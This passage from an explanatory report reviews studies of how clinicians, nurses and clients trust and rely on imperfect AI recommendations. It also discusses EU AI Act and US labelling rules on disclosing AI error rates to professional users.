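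Participants worked on one of two sets of cases. In one set, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, where the AI made its first error. In the other set, trust in the fifth recommendation was 3.5. Participants gave these ratings before they learned that the AI was wrong, so many probably noticed a problem. Yet 28 of the 68 participants accepted the recommendation.

Across all the cases, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones. That made 66% of their decisions correct, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. They were selective, but not nearly enough for a system that was wrong more often than right.

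Even after repeated errors, 53 of the 68 participants accepted the AI's correct recommendation in the 17th case. Trust fell by about one point over the 21 cases in one set and hardly changed in the other. The sets contained different cases, and only one had a time limit, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

These results are limited because most participants were nurses, who may not usually make diagnoses, and the researchers couldn't check anyone's qualifications. In an exploratory analysis, people with more than ten years of experience showed a larger gap between their trust in right and wrong recommendations. This fits the mammogram results, but the sample is small.

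*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a similar gap between trust and behaviour among radiographers and student radiographers. Their trust in an imperfect AI fell after they saw its feedback, but they still tended to follow its diagnoses. Following the AI helped them overall but led them into errors in some cases.

Seeing the results of treatment may not solve the problem. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers hadn't told participants whether the AI had been tested, and they suspect participants assumed that it had been and that it was free of errors.

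### Doctors who ignore good advice

Other doctors follow AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists made their own decisions before seeing an AI's advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

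The dermatologists' caution saved them from most of the AI's errors, but it also made them miss most of the correct answers they could have gained. They gained 139 correct answers from the AI and lost 82, a net gain of 57. If they had always followed the AI in these cases, they would have gained 1,384 and lost 569, a net gain of 815. This difference depends on how often the AI was right in this experiment, which a doctor couldn't have known in advance.

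The order of events may explain some of the difference between these dermatologists and the nurses who accepted half of the wrong advice. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while the nurses saw the case and the AI's recommendation together. Accepting a sensible-looking diagnosis is easier than admitting that one's own was wrong. Choudhury and colleagues also point out that the dermatologists were specialists classifying images, while their own participants were mostly nurses reading short case descriptions.

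Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions didn't improve their performance. The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

Suppose a radiologist thinks, before looking at an X-ray, that there is a 50% chance the patient has pneumonia. A shadow on the image raises this to 80%, and the AI also says 80%. If the two judgements were independent, the odds would be 4 to 1 multiplied by 4 to 1, or 16 to 1, and the chance of pneumonia would be 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds nothing, and the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the judgements as independent will then be too confident when the AI agrees, even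 if they give the AI too little weight when it disagrees.

An absurd mistake could lead a radiologist who already gives the AI too little weight to give it even less. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that unless radiologists can overcome their errors in weighing the AI's advice, it is usually best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human assisted by AI. This avoids having to combine two opinions, but someone still has to know which cases the AI handles well.

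Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), ten describe over-reliance or related biases. The review also cites studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the AI was still performing within the expected range.

### When the professional makes the mistake

Clients often deal with a professional who uses AI rather than with the AI itself. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied whom clients blame in this situation. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, a fairly plausible error with moderate stakes. Then the adviser found the error in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check, or the AI stepped in automatically. Every student ended up with a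 valid schedule.

Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7:

| How the schedule was checked | No error | Error, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser used a rule book | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Adviser asked the AI | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI checked automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The adviser's error reduced trust in the adviser even though it did no lasting harm. The drop appeared smaller when the AI was involved, but the differences between the three versions were not significant. Participants' trust in the AI also didn't differ significantly between the versions where it caught an error and those where there was no error to catch.

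A follow-up by the same team, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), moved the experiment to medicine. The 166 participants watched a video of an ultrasound scan for blood clots and imagined that they were the patient. In half the versions, the technician made two errors, such as losing sight of the vein, and then corrected them. The errors again lowered participants' opinions of the technician, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect was larger or smaller than in the advising study.

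In a new finding, participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when the technician asked the AI for help (5.0) or used a reference book (4.6). These averages include the scans without errors. A technician who stops twice to consult a book may look unsure even when nothing is wrong, while automatic monitoring looks like part of the equipment.

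The AI was always right in both studies, so they don't show how clients react when a professional passes on an AI's mistake. If clients mainly hold the professional responsible, a doctor who repeats an absurd AI error could lose patients' trust even if the patients know the AI made it. The doctor would then have a good reason to drop a tool after one silly mistake, even if it were more accurate than the alternatives.

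### What developers must tell professional users

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, to provide instructions for use that state how accurate the system is and what known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

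These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover an image classifier built solely for the battlefield.

Article 13 requires much of what belongs in an error profile, but it allows a vaguer document. If the rules applied to the tool that misreads 30% of handwritten receipts and 2% of printed ones, a developer could plausibly comply by stating that the tool is 95% accurate and that handwriting may reduce its accuracy. A bookkeeper would learn where to look for errors, but not that a handwritten receipt is 15 times as likely as a printed one to be misread. The Act also doesn't require developers to say which errors users will probably overlook.

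The instructions may never reach the person who needs them, because the Act directs them to the organisation that deploys the system. A nurse who sees a recommendation on a screen depends on the hospital to pass them on. The requirement about automation bias may not achieve much either, since general warnings had inconsistent effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

Article 13 also covers information that helps users interpret a system's output, but explanations can backfire. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people evaluate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI's ratings. For three of the applicants, the AI's rating was 40% below their true suitability, which would be a severe error for a real applicant but not necessarily an absurd one. Participants trusted the AI less when its ratings were wrong. The researchers attribute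 this to violated expectations, though they revised that part of their analysis after registering their plans. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who didn't.

The general US labelling rule for prescription medical devices is less specific than the EU Act. It requires makers to give practitioners the information they need to use a device safely, including relevant hazards and precautions, but it doesn't require error rates for each kind of case.

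In the example of 1,000 brain scans, a radiologist might therefore learn only that the tool is about 95% accurate. With an error profile, the radiologist would also learn that 48 of the tool's 84 alarms are false, and that it misses a bleed in only 4 of the 916 scans it doesn't flag.
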